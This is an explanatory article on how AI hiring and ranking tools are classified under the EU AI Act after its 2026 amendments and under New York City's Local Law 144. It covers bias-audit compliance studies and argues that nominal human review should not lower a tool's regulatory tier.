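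Terms of service that forbid customers to rank applicants do not keep a tool out of the high-risk category if the sales material shows customers how to do it, because the intended purpose includes what the provider writes in its advertising and technical documents. The European Commission would also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A customer who turns an exempt file-preparation tool into a ranking tool can take on the provider's duties.

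A vendor might instead split the software, selling one part that extracts skills from CVs and another that orders the files. The European Commission would assess the parts together if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The scope of this principle is unclear because another passage of the draft seems to deny the exemption to any system that is part of a complex interconnected setup, including agents. On that reading, even an agent that only renames files could be high-risk if it works alongside others in a hiring process.

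### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It left the four conditions and the profiling rule alone but changed much around them:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rules for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
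| Start of the rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of exempt systems | Included a short summary of the provider's grounds and the countries where it sells the system | Still compulsory, but without those two items |
| AI used only for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes in a product | Unclear whether it was a safety component | Not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety |
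| AI in machinery | The AI Act's high-risk requirements applied directly | Machinery law will contain equivalent requirements |

Lawmakers delayed the rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Medical devices remain under the Act, although the European Commission may remove requirements that duplicate medical device law.

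The change to registration is small but unfortunate. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems, so keeping it preserved some transparency. But the public entry will now show which condition a provider relied on without explaining why. An authority can still request the full reasoning, but a rejected applicant or a researcher will have little to challenge.

An Annex III system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors of ranking software therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, though this may be hard because companies update AI products often.

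The guidelines on classification are late too. The Act required them by February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 June, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The final guidelines will not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the conditions mean.

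### How clearly the tiers sort real systems

The best-known test of the tiers found that many systems were hard to place. In March 2023, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, published a study of 106 AI systems used in companies. Its own team, not the systems' makers, did the classifying:

| appliedAI's classification | Share of the 106 systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
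| Low-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Unclear cases were common in employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. The sample did not represent all AI systems, and a different team might have reached different results, as the experts who classified health apps did.

The study also predates the final Act, including the four conditions of Article 6(3). These conditions could reduce uncertainty by giving providers specific questions to answer, or increase it by adding boundaries, such as the one between preparing an assessment and making one. A comparable count under the final text is hard to find. Providers' own assessments will not supply one soon, because providers do not have to write them until December 2027.

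An earlier survey of makers gave a different picture. appliedAI and several partners asked 113 European AI start-ups about their own products, and a third expected to be in the high-risk tier, while the European Commission had estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be. The start-ups gained nothing by choosing a lower tier in a survey, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would classify themselves when money was at stake. But the gap suggests that the draft law's boundaries were difficult for those who would have to apply them.

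Newer evidence is mostly legal analysis. The draft guidelines take almost 150 pages to explain Annex III and its exemptions, which should help providers whose products resemble one of the examples. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the reform would move the unclear distinction between informing and driving care to the boundary of the lowest class, where a mistake matters more. The AI Act has a similar weakness, because its vaguest distinction determines whether most of the duties apply.

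### New York's test of substantial assistance

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers screen applicants or choose employees for promotion. Since enforcement began in July 2023, an employer using a covered tool has needed an independent bias audit from the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

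The law applies only if the tool's score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase in its rules. The employer must do one of the following:

1. Rely only on the tool's output.
2. Give the output more weight than any other single criterion.
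3. Use the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Suppose an employer combines the ranking tool's score with an interview and a recruiter's reading of the file. The New York law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third and the score never overrules the other two. In Europe the tool would be high-risk with either set of weights, because it ranks people.

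A score's formal weight may also differ from its actual influence. A recruiter who sees the tool's score before reading the file may adjust their own rating to match it. A score that formally counts for a third of the decision would then influence two-thirds of it. The law does apply if the employer uses the score alone to decide who gets an interview, even if a person later chooses whom to hire, because screening is a covered decision.

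### What a missing audit means

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit could be in any of several positions:

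| Employer's position | Is it lawful? | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | Yes | Purchase records and the settings of its hiring software |
| It uses a tool but gives the output too little weight for the law to apply | Yes | The weights, and records of how often recruiters depart from the output |
| It uses a covered tool without an audit | No | The same records |
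| It has published an audit that investigators could not find | Possibly, depending on where it posted the audit | The audit and its location |

Outsiders can see none of the evidence in the last column, except perhaps the audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell from a missing document whether the employer had to produce one. An employer that considers itself outside the law does not have to publish that conclusion or its reasons, whereas European providers will at least have to register and document theirs.

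The law may even discourage employers from publishing audit results. A summary that shows one group passing at half the rate of another could help someone bring a discrimination claim, while an employer that decides the law does not apply publishes nothing. The posted audits may come disproportionately from employers with good results, so they are a poor guide to how hiring tools perform.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not confirmed breaches, but the difference suggests that the department's review missed a lot.

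The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two from July 2023 to June 2025. When the auditors tested the city's telephone line for complaints, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. Better call handling would help, but the main problem is that applicants who receive no notice have no reason to know that software scored them. The worst breach of the law is therefore the least likely to produce a complaint. The department said it would act on most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

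### Whether a person's presence should lower the tier

Regulators have good reason to place lighter duties on software that only assists human decisions. A recruiter who reads an application independently can catch a mistake in the software's score before the applicant loses an interview. Software that only converts CVs to a common format does not need the same controls as software that rejects people. If the same duties applied to software that assists and software that decides, companies would have less reason to choose the safer design.

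Genuine review costs much more than nominal review. Suppose an employer processes 5,000 applications a year and pays recruiters $40 an hour. Spending five minutes on each application would cost about $16,700, while spending ten seconds accepting the software's recommendation would cost about $560. If either counts as human judgement and removes the need for a $10,000 bias audit, the cheapest choice is to add a nominal reviewer. These prices are hypothetical, but the incentive exists whenever a nominal reviewer costs less than the duties the reviewer removes.

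Such a reviewer may add very little protection. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Hiring is a different task, but an unsuitable ranking is usually harder to recognise than a dangerous command, and the recruiter may have hundreds to review.

The European Commission partly answers this objection in its draft guidelines, which state that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk tier "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, warns employers that a tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. This rules out the easiest way to reach a lower tier, though a provider can still describe an evaluation as preparation. An authority can check that claim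 by examining what the software produces, without having to judge how attentively every customer reads it.

New York's rule is easier to satisfy with nominal review because it depends on how each employer uses the output. Employers can apply the department's definition by comparing weights, which is easier than deciding whether an influence is "material". But an employer can quickly write down equal weights, and the rule does not require it to show that recruiters follow them.

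Employers and software companies object to the burden of these laws. When New York was writing its rules, BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued that independent audits were not feasible because the auditing field was too new. In Europe, complaints about the cost of compliance helped persuade lawmakers to delay and simplify the Act. These are fair reasons to make audits cheaper or phase them in, but they do not justify lighter duties for an employer that cannot show its reviewers affect decisions.

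A better rule would make the lower tier depend on evidence that human review is effective. An employer could record how often recruiters depart from the software's ranking, but that number alone would be as hard to interpret as Canada's record of overrides. It would be more informative to have recruiters judge a random sample of files before seeing the scores, especially if the sample included applicants the software had ranked low.

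If one in ten of the 360 applicants whose files the recruiter never reads deserved an interview, a random sample of 20 would include at least one such applicant about 88% of the time. Reading those 20 files at five minutes each would take less than two hours and would give the employer some evidence about mistaken rejections, the errors it is otherwise least likely to notice.
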